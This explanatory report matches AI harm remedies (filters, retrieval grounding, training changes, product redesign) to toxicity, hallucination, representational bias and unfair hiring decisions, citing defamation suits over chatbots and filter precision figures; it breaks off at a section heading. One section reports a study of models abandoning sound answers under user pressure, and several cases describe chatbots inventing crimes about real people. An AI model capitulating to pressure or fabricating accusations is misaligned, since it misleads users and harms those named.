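# Which remedies suit which AI harms: output filters, retrieval grounding, training changes and product redesign

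## The four harms and the four kinds of remedy

Artificial intelligence systems can harm people through the text and pictures they generate and the decisions they inform. The companies that build and deploy these systems can reduce these harms by filtering what a model produces, giving it documents to answer from, changing its training, or redesigning the product around it. Each of these remedies acts at a particular point in the system, so one that works well against abusive language may do nothing about false statements or unequal hiring decisions.

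A hypothetical recruitment assistant, bought by a logistics company, illustrates the four harms. It answers applicants' questions, writes messages to them, makes pictures for job adverts and ranks CVs. Toxicity occurs when an applicant asks for the third time when she will hear back, and the assistant drafts a reply calling her a pest whom nobody would hire. Hallucination occurs when another applicant asks whether the company sponsors work visas and the assistant politely says yes, although the company has never sponsored one. Representational bias appears when the marketing department orders forty pictures of warehouse managers and thirty-eight show men, though a third of the company's own managers are women. Group unfairness appears in the CV ranking, where 30% of applicants under fifty reach the shortlist but only 15% of equally qualified applicants over fifty do.

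### What the four words mean

Toxicity means abusive, hateful or demeaning language in a model's output. Much of the research uses a narrower definition from Perspective, Google's tool for scoring online comments: language that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) applied this definition to text from language models, but cautioned that judgements of toxicity vary with the rater, their cultural background and the context they infer. Sarcasm, for example, is hard to judge. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), researchers have labelled effectively the same data "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive", so a toxicity figure means little unless the definition is given.

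A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace these "plausible yet incorrect statements" to training and testing that reward guessing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation", partly because "hallucination" attributes a human trait to a machine. In the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST also applies the term to output that departs from the material in the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output.

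An answer can be supported by its source and still be false, or be true without support. Suppose a company's handbook promises 25 days of leave, and last month the company raised the figure to 28 without updating the handbook. If the assistant answers "25", its answer is supported but false. If it answers "28" with only the handbook as a source, its answer is true but unsupported. The first answer passes a test against the handbook and fails a test against the facts, while the second does the reverse. Studies of hallucination use both kinds of test, and the percentages from one are not interchangeable with those from the other.

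Toxic and false output are defined independently, though people often group them as "bad output". The visa answer is polite but wrong. A message telling a job applicant that eleven employers have turned him down and he should take the hint is abusive even if every word is accurate. Some sentences are both toxic and false, such as an invented claim that people of a certain nationality steal. Published classifications also blur the distinction. In *LLM Harms*, a review of 200 studies, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) searched for misinformation and toxic content together as "content-based" harms, but put hallucination under a separate heading.

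Representational bias is a skewed, stereotyped or demeaning portrayal of a social group across a system's outputs. Identifying it requires many outputs and a baseline. A single picture of a male warehouse manager shows nothing, but if thirty-eight of forty pictures show men, that pattern can be compared with the company's actual managers. NIST gives the example of image generators that underrepresent women and racial minorities when a user asks for CEOs, doctors, lawyers or judges. It adds that these models have difficulty producing non-stereotyped pictures even when explicitly asked to.

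Group unfairness is a difference between groups in the decisions or errors they receive from a system, as measured by a stated criterion. For the CV ranking, the criterion was the share of equally qualified people who reach the shortlist. A system can satisfy one criterion and fail another. A difference between groups also does not by itself show whether anyone was harmed. NIST points out that harm means being made worse off than some baseline, and people disagree about what the baseline should be for disparities between groups. NIST's own examples only cover cases in which someone ends up worse off than they would be without an AI system.

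The word "bias" covers both the pictures and the ranking, which is why the two get confused. A skewed portrayal affects how a group appears to people who see the advert, while an unequal decision affects whether its members get an interview. The company could balance its pictures perfectly and still reject older applicants, or rank applicants fairly while its adverts are full of men. The pictures can be checked by counting the people in them, but checking the ranking requires outcomes for real applicants whose group membership is known. NIST mentions both "representational" and "allocative" harms but puts them under a single risk, harmful bias and homogenization. Chen and colleagues separate them more, listing representational harms among the direct effects of a model's output and high-stakes decisions among the harms of its downstream uses.

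### How a language model is built

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It contains a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, often removing harmful text and duplicates and trying to improve the coverage of different topics. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards.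 In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples from the field they care about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer.

An applicant cannot yet use the model. Developers first combine it with a chat interface, web access, filters and other components to make what the report calls an AI system. The report's example is ChatGPT, a system built around the model GPT-5. The distinction matters for remedies because the company that bought the recruitment assistant can still change much of the system, even though it probably has no access to the pretraining data and perhaps none to the weights.

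People can intervene at five points to reduce a harm. The earliest is the training data, where a developer can remove abusive text or rebalance the data. Rebalancing changes the share or weight of groups and labels by sampling, weighting or adding examples. The next point is the model's weights, which fine-tuning alters directly. Changes to the data and the weights are both training changes, and they stay with the model wherever it is used.

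Retrieval grounding adds relevant text to the model's prompt without changing its weights. When an applicant asks about visas, the system searches the company's policy documents, puts the relevant passage into the prompt and has the model answer from it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model doesn't retain the passage, so the system must fetch it again for the next applicant who asks about visas.

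An output filter, often called a guardrail, is a separate check that blocks or alters what a model produces. It may also check what users send in. Product redesign can leave the model unchanged and instead change what the product does, whom it serves, or how people use its output. For example, a company might have a recruiter approve every message, or stop ranking CVs by machine.

### Classifiers and their errors

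Most output filters contain a classifier, a program that assigns an item to a category. It usually gives the item a score and compares that score with a threshold, the cut-off above which the item counts as a positive. Perspective scores run from 0 to 1, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains a toxicity score of 0.7 as meaning that seven readers in ten would find the comment toxic. Whoever runs the filter sets the threshold and so decides whether 0.7 is bad enough to block.

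A false positive is an item that the classifier flags wrongly, such as a harmless message that a toxicity filter blocks. A false negative is an item that it should have flagged but did not. The filter's false-positive rate is the share of all harmless messages that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of all toxic messages that it misses. "Positive" means that an item has the property the classifier looks for, whether that property is good or bad. For a toxicity filter it means "toxic", and for a CV classifier that looks for suitable candidates it means "suitable", so the CV classifier's false negatives are suitable applicants whom it passes over.

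Suppose the recruitment assistant drafts 1,000 messages and 50 of them are toxic. With the threshold at 0.5, a filter catches 40 of the toxic messages, a false-negative rate of 20%, and blocks 95 of the 950 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the number of harmless messages blocked to 19, or 2%, but the filter then misses 25 of the toxic ones, or half. With the same classifier, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Most of the 135 messages blocked at the lower threshold are harmless, even though the filter blocks only 10% of harmless messages, because the base rate of toxic messages (how common they are before any prediction) is only 5%.

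Averages like these can hide where the errors fall. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested language models as toxicity classifiers on 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already judged. The crowd found 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, judged against the other raters, the rate rose from 6% to 10%. Haiku classed "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic but accepted the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

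A stricter threshold did not fix this. When Yue and Vance let each of seven language models flag only as many comments as the crowd had, every model still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as harmless comments with none. This is a problem for a product that writes to applicants, because it says "you" in nearly every sentence. It also matters to the many researchers and moderators who must replace Perspective when it closes at the end of 2026 and will probably turn to language models.

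### Two published schemes

Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for developers, arranges remedies in four layers. They correspond fairly well to the places described above.

| Layer | Examples from Microsoft | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Choosing a model that suits the task; fine-tuning it | Training change, or choice of another model |
| Safety system | Content filters; detection of attempts to subvert the system's instructions | Output filter |
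| System message and grounding | Standing instructions to the model; retrieval from trusted sources | Retrieval grounding and instructions |
| User experience | Limits on what users can enter; checks on inputs and outputs; honest documentation | Product redesign, with some filtering |

In an earlier account of the same scheme, Microsoft explained that the model and the safety system are usually part of the platform and serve many applications, while the other layers depend on each application's purpose. This division is useful to a buyer such as the logistics company, which can use an off-the-shelf content filter but must decide for itself which of its policies the assistant should consult.

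The scheme suits a firm that builds on a finished model, so it has no layer for pretraining data, and its user experience layer covers the interface and its documentation but not whether a machine should rank CVs at all. The layers also correspond to parts of the software rather than to types of harm. The content filters sort text by severity into five categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm and task adherence. None of these covers falsehood. The hate and fairness filter can't detect unfair CV ranking either, because it reads one text at a time and can't compare how often two groups reach a shortlist.

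*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, December 2025) is a much larger inventory. It sorts 831 mitigations, its word for remedies, into four categories and 23 subcategories. The mitigations come from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research organisations had published since 2023. Operational processes such as testing and monitoring account for 36% of the mitigations, governance and oversight for 30%, transparency and accountability for 21%, and technical and security measures for 12%. The remaining 2% did not fit any category.

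The remedies for the recruitment assistant are spread across this inventory. The examples that accompany the taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* list reinforcement learning from human feedback under model alignment, data curation under data governance, and filters under both model safety engineering and content safety controls. The examples do not include retrieval grounding.

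The taxonomy does not match mitigations to harms. Saeri and colleagues considered grouping the mitigations by the risk each addresses, but found they could fit more of them into a structure based on the stages of a system's life and the split between technical and human measures. Part of the difficulty was that only seven of their 13 source frameworks link mitigations to risks explicitly, while two do so by implication and four not at all. The team calls such a mapping "a critical next step" and says that the taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or the way mitigations interact. As of April 2026, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) still listed a systematic mapping between risks and mitigations as under exploration in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, which presents a tool for browsing the same group's datasets.

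Some looser links do exist. NIST tags each of its suggested actions with the relevant risks, but the tags are broad. One action, setting minimum performance thresholds before a launch, is tagged for confabulation, hateful content and weapons information. Skewed pictures and unequal performance share one tag, so a company worried about its CV ranking would be sent to the same list as one worried about its adverts. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM tool that goes further. A user describes an intended application, a language model proposes the likely risks, and the tool returns controls linked to each of them. To support the tool, the team cites more than 5,700 visits to its online demonstration and favourable informal feedback, which are evidence of interest but little evidence that the controls reduce the risks.

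Records of real incidents leave the same gap. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined 9,705 entries from three incident repositories and extended the MIT taxonomy to cover what organisations and others reportedly did afterwards. They had to add four categories, including legal enforcement and "Avoidance & Denial", and the four together accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels. A reported response may be only an announcement, and the study did not check whether anyone carried it out or whether it prevented a recurrence.

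## What makes a remedy fit a harm

The case for matching remedies to harms is that each remedy acts at a particular point in the chain from training data to final decision, and harms enter that chain at different points. A remedy applied at the wrong point therefore leaves the cause in place and either misses the harm or only hides it.

A remedy can fit a harm without removing its cause if the harm has to pass the point where the remedy acts and can be recognised there. An abusive message from the recruitment assistant hurts an applicant when she reads it, so a filter that stops the message prevents the harm, even if the model writes a similar one the next day. A filter on the CV ranking would fail, because a rejection looks the same whether or not the applicant's age played a part in it. The drawback of relying on a filter is that the harm returns whenever somebody uses the same model without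 it.

### Where harms begin

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two models that disadvantage women, only one of which improves when more women are added to its data. A medical researcher finds that her model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker builds a model that predicts from CVs who would make a suitable lab technician, using ratings that people gave to candidates. It favours men, and adding many more women to the data changes nothing. More data helped the medical model because it had been trained on too few women, but the hiring model had learned from prejudiced ratings, and the ratings of the added women were prejudiced too.

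The story is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs. Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by writing the chain as a series of functions. Y is the quality a developer wants to predict, such as true suitability, and Y′ is the label that stands in for it, such as a rating. A measurement function t turns Y into Y′, a sampling function s picks the people who enter the dataset, and training produces a function f that predicts Y′ from what the data record about each person. Collecting more data changes only s. If the fault lies in t, the new records are mismeasured in the same way, and f reproduces the prejudice from a larger sample.

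The framework lists seven sources of harm, which can overlap. Historical bias arises when data accurately record an unequal world. Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some people or places. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it did worse on some pictures from India and Pakistan. Measurement bias is the problem with the hiring ratings. It also affects tools that use arrests to measure crime, because police patrol minority communities more heavily.

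Harms can also enter after the data are complete. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in which the same signal means different things. For example, a general tool may class a Chicago rapper's lyrics as aggression. Learning bias comes from the goal of the training. Shrinking a model, for example, can reduce its accuracy most on rare kinds of data. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one common face benchmark and 4.4% in another, so these tests did not reveal how badly commercial systems performed on them. Deployment bias comes from a mismatch between a system's purpose and its use, as when courts use scores designed to predict future crimes to help set sentence lengths.

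Suresh and Guttag suggest remedies for particular biases. Better sampling suits representation bias, better labels may suit measurement bias, and interfaces that help people weigh a prediction against other information may suit deployment bias. They decline to give a checklist of remedies because it would imply that a complete and general set of solutions exists.

Better models may in time reduce abuse and falsehood, since they may have more knowledge and follow instructions more closely, but they would not remove all of these harms. A better model trained on the co-worker's data would reproduce the prejudiced ratings more exactly. A more capable recruitment assistant would still lack the logistics company's policy on visa sponsorship if nobody had provided it. When a court uses a risk score for sentencing, the mistake is the court's choice to use the score that way, and a more accurate score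 does not correct it.

### Four diagnostic questions

The matching argument leads to four questions about any harm, and each of them tests whether one kind of remedy could reach it.

A filter that checks outputs one at a time can detect a harm only if it is visible in a single output. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, notes that harms from bias "are often not visible in individual outputs" and may appear only as patterns across users.

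Retrieval grounding can supply a correct answer if one exists in a source the system could consult. Otherwise, the best available response is usually to decline to answer.

If training taught the model the behaviour, changing the training data or the rewards addresses the cause. Retraining is a poor way to supply a fact that changed last week.

If a system should not be doing a task at all, the remedy is to change the product, because improving the model only makes the system better at that task. Suresh and Guttag likewise treat not deploying a system as a possible result of their analysis.

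| Harm in the recruitment assistant | Visible in one output? | Correct answer in a source? | Taught by training? | Right task for the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive reply | Usually | No, there is no fact to look up | Probably, from abusive text | Yes, perhaps with a recruiter's approval |
| False answer about visas | Only beside the company's policy | Yes, in the policy | Partly, because training rewards guessing | Yes, if the assistant can decline to answer |
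| Pictures of mostly male managers | No | Staff records give a baseline | Probably, from skewed pictures | Perhaps not, if photographs of real staff would do |
| Fewer older applicants shortlisted | No | No | Probably, if it learned from past hiring | Doubtful |

A harm can require more than one remedy. To avoid the false visa answer, the system needs the policy document and a model that indicates when the document does not cover the question.

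### When a model invents a crime

An invented accusation against a real person is a harder case. In 2023 ChatGPT stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. The output contains the accusation but nothing that shows it is false, since the same sentence could be true of somebody else. A simple filter can therefore detect Hood's name, but not that the accusation is false.

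OpenAI appears to have chosen that option. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. The first reports that his name broke ChatGPT came about a month after his threat, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. The practice became widely known in late November 2024, when users found that "David Mayer" had the same effect. They soon found that Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza did too. Turley, a law professor, had complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. OpenAI did not explain the blocked names to Ars Technica, which inferred that the others also came from complaints about false statements.

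The filter stopped ChatGPT from making false statements about the listed people, but it also blocked every true one. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt produced an error and ended the chat. Even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards triggered the error. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, also showed that the name in faint type inside an image could halt another user's session. OpenAI soon lifted the block on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name.

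The filter left the model unchanged. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's developer testing site or its API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. Willison (2024) likewise reported that only the consumer apps were affected. A company using the API could therefore still receive an accusation blocked in OpenAI's own app. The filter also did not protect people who were not on the list, such as Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, or anyone about whom ChatGPT had not yet invented a claim.

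Training rewards guessing, so changing it would act nearer the cause of false claims, but it is an awkward way to correct one person's record. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that when the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. In March 2025 noyb (2025) filed another complaint, with Norway's data protection authority, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in the EU's data protection law. By then ChatGPT could search the web when someone asked about a person, and it had stopped repeating the story. noyb credited the search, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*,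 but noyb and Holmen feared that the model still contained the false information.

Retrieving the right page is not enough to prevent a false answer. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. In 2025, according to Keene's lawsuit, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, stated that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that each summary linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. The model may have confused Keene with Hall. heise online describes a similar error in which ChatGPT presented a court reporter as the criminal in cases he had covered. A document that mentions someone alongside a crime they did not commit can lead a model to make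 this mistake.

Companies have reported the same problem. In a suit described by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that an AI Overview described a nonexistent case against it by Minnesota's attorney general, that the cited sources did not support the claim, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. A federal court sent the suit back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026. A Munich court found that Google's summaries had conflated two publishers with disreputable companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court issued a temporary injunction and, as Techdirt reported in July 2026, treated the overview as Google's own content.

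The legal consequences of a false statement depend partly on the product that delivers it. In May 2025, Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a genuine lawsuit and, after several failed attempts, received an invented allegation that Walters had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026). The court's grounds included the journalist's knowledge that the output was false, OpenAI's warnings about errors and a lack of evidence that the company had been negligent (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), considers the case too weak to teach much, but adds that this kind of lawsuit has no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat it.

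In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin declined to extend that reasoning to Keene's case. He wrote that an ordinary person who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts, and that a link makes the summary look verified, so many users will not read further. The ruling lets most of the claim proceed but doesn't decide whether Google defamed Keene. It suggests that a warning which suits a chatbot may not suit a search page, where people have less reason to doubt what they read. Keene's amended complaint of October 14 alleges that Google kept publishing false statements about him until late September, including that he was a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin" (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). If that is right, the problem persisted for more than a year after Keene complained to Google three times in mid-2025. He says Google apologized each time.

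### Finding the cause from outside

Outsiders often cannot tell why a system failed, and even the engineers who run it can misdiagnose the failure. This makes it hard to choose a remedy by cause. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, its input or the surrounding software, and describes how people confuse them. For example, teams blame the model for being unreliable when they have given it conflicting instructions, or blame its logic when an external tool has broken. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

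Asking a chatbot why it caused a harm is unreliable, because its account of its own programming is another generated answer and may be as false as the output that did the harm. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because Bard, its earlier chatbot, falsely accused him of sexual assault. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he also accuses Google of deliberately building bias against him into the model, and that he got this claim from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines the theory as a way to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In July a Delaware judge refused to reject the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence.

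An outsider can answer most of the diagnostic questions without access to the model, by comparing many outputs, looking for a source that contains the answer, and judging whether a machine should be doing the task. Only the question about training usually requires inside knowledge. Trying a remedy also provides evidence. When more data on women failed to change the hiring model, its builder had reason to suspect the ratings. This evidence is weaker when something else has changed too. ChatGPT's false story about Holmen disappeared after the product gained web search, but the underlying model had also been updated, so search may not be the only reason.

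### A test with four kinds of pressure

If different failures need different remedies, then a remedy aimed at one of them should work less well on the others. In April 2026 Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, tested this on a neighbouring problem, the tendency of language models to abandon a sound answer when a user pushes against it. They wrote or generated 90 questions that use philosophy to apply four kinds of pressure:

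- Epistemic destabilization: nobody can be certain of anything.
- Value nullification: values have no objective basis.
- Authority inversion: the model's reasoning has no more authority than any other.
- Identity dissolution: the model has no lasting self, so its earlier answers do not bind it.

The questions covered facts, ethics, safety, social norms and the model's descriptions of itself. Each had a neutral version, a version with a single challenge, and a longer conversation with mounting challenges. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers and scored each change as none, partial or full. In 77.6% of 152 cases, it agreed with a human rater on whether the model had given way. Two human raters agreed with each other in 70% of 30 cases, so people also found this hard to judge.

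After a single challenge, models gave way at least partly on between 23.3% (Nemotron 3 Super) and 86.7% (Ministral 8B) of answers. Full reversals were much rarer, at 1.1% to 12.2%. Only DeepSeek V3.1's rate differed significantly between kinds of pressure, at 77.3% for authority questions and 30.4% to 39.1% for the others (p = 0.0068). But Au and Noronha tested eight model configurations, and this result narrowly misses the p < 0.00625 threshold that a strict correction for eight tests would require. The evidence for four separate weaknesses is therefore thin.

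The remedies worked unevenly, though Au and Noronha describe their effects in words rather than rates. An instruction telling the model that it had a stable identity helped mainly against identity dissolution, which is consistent with the matching argument. A broader instruction to keep to evidence-based positions helped against all four kinds of pressure and reduced capitulation more than any other single prompt-based remedy. The four may share a cause, such as training that favours agreement with the user, which would explain why one remedy helped against all of them. Asking the model to reason through the challenge first sometimes backfired, because the model went over both sides and drifted towards the user's view.

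Another broad remedy changed how the model chose its words. Language models give each possible next word a score, called a logit. The method calculates these scores for both the neutral question (ℓₙ) and the pressured one (ℓₚ), then combines them as (1 + α)ℓₙ − αℓₚ, where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5 and "yes" scores 2 after the neutral question but 4 under pressure. Its new score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, which is lower than its neutral score because pressure had raised it. The method produced substantial reductions, especially in epistemic destabilization and value nullification. It needs a neutral version of every question, which the benchmark supplies but a user in an ordinary conversation does not.

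Combining remedies helped in some of these tests but not others, so applying every remedy may not be the safest choice. The two helpful instructions worked better together than either did alone. But sampling several answers and picking one brought no reliable benefit when added to the reasoning prompt, and in some conditions seemed to make the over-reasoning worse. The best result came from combining the word-score method with activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity to push it towards holding its position. On a small model, Mistral 7B, this combination reduced capitulation almost to zero. Steering could also make a model resist good arguments, and Au and Noronha could not rule that out with only about six test questions for each kind of pressure.

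## Output filters and toxicity

Output filters suit toxicity better than the other three harms because a filter can often detect an insult from the message alone, without a policy document, staff records or the results of other applicants. Some filters can compare an answer with its source or track decisions over time, but only if they have that extra information. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that ordinary filters can let through misleading medical advice or discrimination that contains no banned words. They work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and present no test results, but their argument follows from what such filters check.

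Even toxicity can't always be judged from the text alone. People quote insults to object to them, and members of a group sometimes use slurs for that group as terms of affection or pride. Whether the same words are an attack may depend on who is speaking and why. Filters often over-block in these cases, meaning they remove acceptable content.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which blocks any text that contains a listed word. It is fast, and anyone can inspect the list. But it ignores context and misses insults made of ordinary words, such as telling a job applicant, "Nobody would hire you." *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that lists of sexual terms suppress the work of sex educators and harmless mentions of body parts.

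A trained classifier, such as Perspective, learns from labelled examples and can pick up combinations of words that no list contains. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes a newer one, LeanGuard, trained on 127,465 labelled conversations. LeanGuard processes the whole text in one step and returns a probability that the text is harmful. It has 395 million weights, which is small compared with most current language models.

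Many newer filters are language models that apply a written policy. Google's ShieldGemma receives the policy, the text and a question about whether the text violates the policy. The filter's score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". A company can change the policy by editing a paragraph, without retraining the model. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) could adjust ShieldGemma through its instructions, but not Meta's Llama Guard 3 or AllenAI's WildGuard, which return fixed kinds of verdict. Written policies also leave some cases undecided. For example, a rule against demeaning people because of their race does not settle how to treat text that quotes a demeaning remark, so the model relies on associations it learned in training.

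Some of these filters write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Na tested whether this helps by training the same base model on the same data with and without the reasoning. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. When Na regenerated a filter's reasoning, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the reasoning mostly justified a decision the model had already reached. Na cautions that the usual benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. It might help more with quotations and reclaimed slurs, which this experiment did not test separately.

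Replacing one filter with another changes what the scores mean. Perspective's users will face this problem when the service closes, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers them no direct migration support. A website that blocks comments scoring above 0.7 on Perspective can't simply keep that threshold with ShieldGemma, because Perspective's score estimates the proportion of readers who would find a comment toxic, while ShieldGemma's is the probability that a text breaks a particular policy. It would need to choose a new threshold by testing ShieldGemma on its own comments.

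### Where the check takes place and how long it takes

A company can check the user's message before the model answers, the answer before the user reads it, or both. Blocking a message saves the computation needed to generate a reply, but it cannot prevent the abusive reply in the recruitment example, because the applicant's question was harmless.

Checking a finished answer delays it, so some products run the filter while the model is still writing. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests whether filters can keep up by comparing how long one check takes with how long the model takes to produce each piece of text. If the filter falls behind, the user may read part of an abusive reply before the system stops it.

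Filters that return only a verdict now add little delay. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check in a production design, with nine checks in ten finishing within about 61 milliseconds. Those times exclude the network and the rest of the application. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for larger filters with 7 to 9 billion weights. It also reports about 4 milliseconds of added delay for a method that looks for signs of harmful intent in the internal activity of a model that is already running.

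In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a filter that wrote out its reasoning took about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 68 milliseconds for one that gave only the label. *RealGuard* (2026) avoids most of this delay by keeping the reasoning inside the model, and takes 27 to 57 milliseconds. These tests used different hardware and texts, so their times can't be used to rank the products, but they show that a filter can be fast enough to check every reply in a chat product.

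Filters are also less reliable on long texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations and found that the share of unsafe passages they detected fell by about 50 percentage points on average as the text grew from roughly 250 words to 32,000.

### Why most blocked replies may be acceptable

When toxic replies are rare, most of the replies a filter blocks can be acceptable, even if its error rates are much lower than in the earlier example of 1,000 messages. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are toxic. A filter that catches 95% of the toxic replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the acceptable ones would block 950 toxic replies and 9,990 acceptable ones. Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 blocked replies would be toxic.

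The share of blocked items that really are toxic is called precision. If b is the base rate, r the share of toxic replies caught and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

If the base rate were 5% instead of 0.1%, the same filter would catch 47,500 toxic replies and wrongly block 9,500 acceptable ones, so its precision would be 83%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for fraud detection systems and finds that precision can vary more than tenfold with the base rate. ROC AUC, a common summary of a detector's accuracy, does not change with the base rate.

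A catch rate of 95% with 1% false positives is also better than filters achieved in some published tests. Na set the threshold so that each filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, and a larger reasoning filter caught 10.1%. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports results at a 5% false-positive limit, where its filter caught 93.2% of harmful responses and the next best caught 65.7%. The table applies some of these rates to the million replies.

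| Filter | Toxic replies caught | Toxic replies missed | Acceptable replies blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical filter: 95% caught, 1% wrongly blocked | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Na's LeanGuard: 44.8% caught, 1% wrongly blocked | 448 | 552 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| Reasoning filter tested by Na: 10.1% caught, 1% wrongly blocked | 101 | 899 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| *Iris Content Guard*: 93.2% caught, 5% wrongly blocked | 932 | 68 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

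The tests behind the last three rows covered many kinds of harmful content, so a filter's results on insults alone could be better or worse. Results also depend on which harmless texts the testers choose. In the *Harmful Intent* tests, at a 1% false-positive rate, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

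Figures from real use vary just as widely. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, cites earlier measurements of three other filters, whose precision on real user traffic was 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7%. Harmful messages made up a few percent of that traffic, but 43.7% of one of the test sets in *Baszta* and all of another. A filter that flags a lot of text can score well on such test sets even if most of the messages it flags in real use are harmless.

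Whether 9,990 wrongly blocked replies are too many depends on what happens after a reply is blocked. The recruitment assistant can write another draft or pass the message to a recruiter, so each mistake does little harm. On a discussion forum, the same error rate would block posts from thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. A company can also use the filter to select replies for human review. Reviewers would then read 10,940 replies instead of a million, but they would not see the 50 toxic replies that the filter missed.

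### Quotations, reclaimed slurs and dialect

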